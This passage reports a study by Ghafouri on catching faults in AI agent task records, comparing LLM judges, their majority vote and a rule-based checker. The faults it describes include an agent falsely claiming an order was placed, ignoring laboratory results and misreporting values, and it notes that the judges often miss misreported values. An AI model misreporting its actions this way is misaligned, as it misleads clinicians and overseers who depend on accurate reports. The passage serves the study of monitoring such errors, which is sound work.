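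Ghafouri attributes the small gain over the best judge to the judges making many of the same errors. A majority of the judges (at least four of the six) caught 87% of the faults, compared with 84% for the average judge. If the judges had missed faults independently, a majority would have caught about 95%.

The majority vote helped most where individual judges were already fairly good. It raised detection from 80% to 90% for false claims that an order had been placed, and from 78% to 85% for ignored laboratory results. For misreported values, it lowered detection from the average judge's 49% to 35%. All 18 of the potentially more harmful faults that the majority missed were misreported values.

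Adding Ghafouri's rule-based checker to the judges helped much more. Alone, the checker caught 71% of the faults, fewer than the judges' majority vote. It missed every wrong code and most wrong units, all of which the judges caught, but it caught 70% of the misreported values, twice as many as the majority vote. Together, the checker and the majority vote caught 97% of the faults.

That figure may be too optimistic for real use, because Ghafouri included clean records only if they had already passed the checker. The checker therefore couldn't raise a false alarm in this test, though it might on records with unusual but valid actions. Someone also has to write its rules for each kind of task, which is much easier for a potassium order than for an essay.
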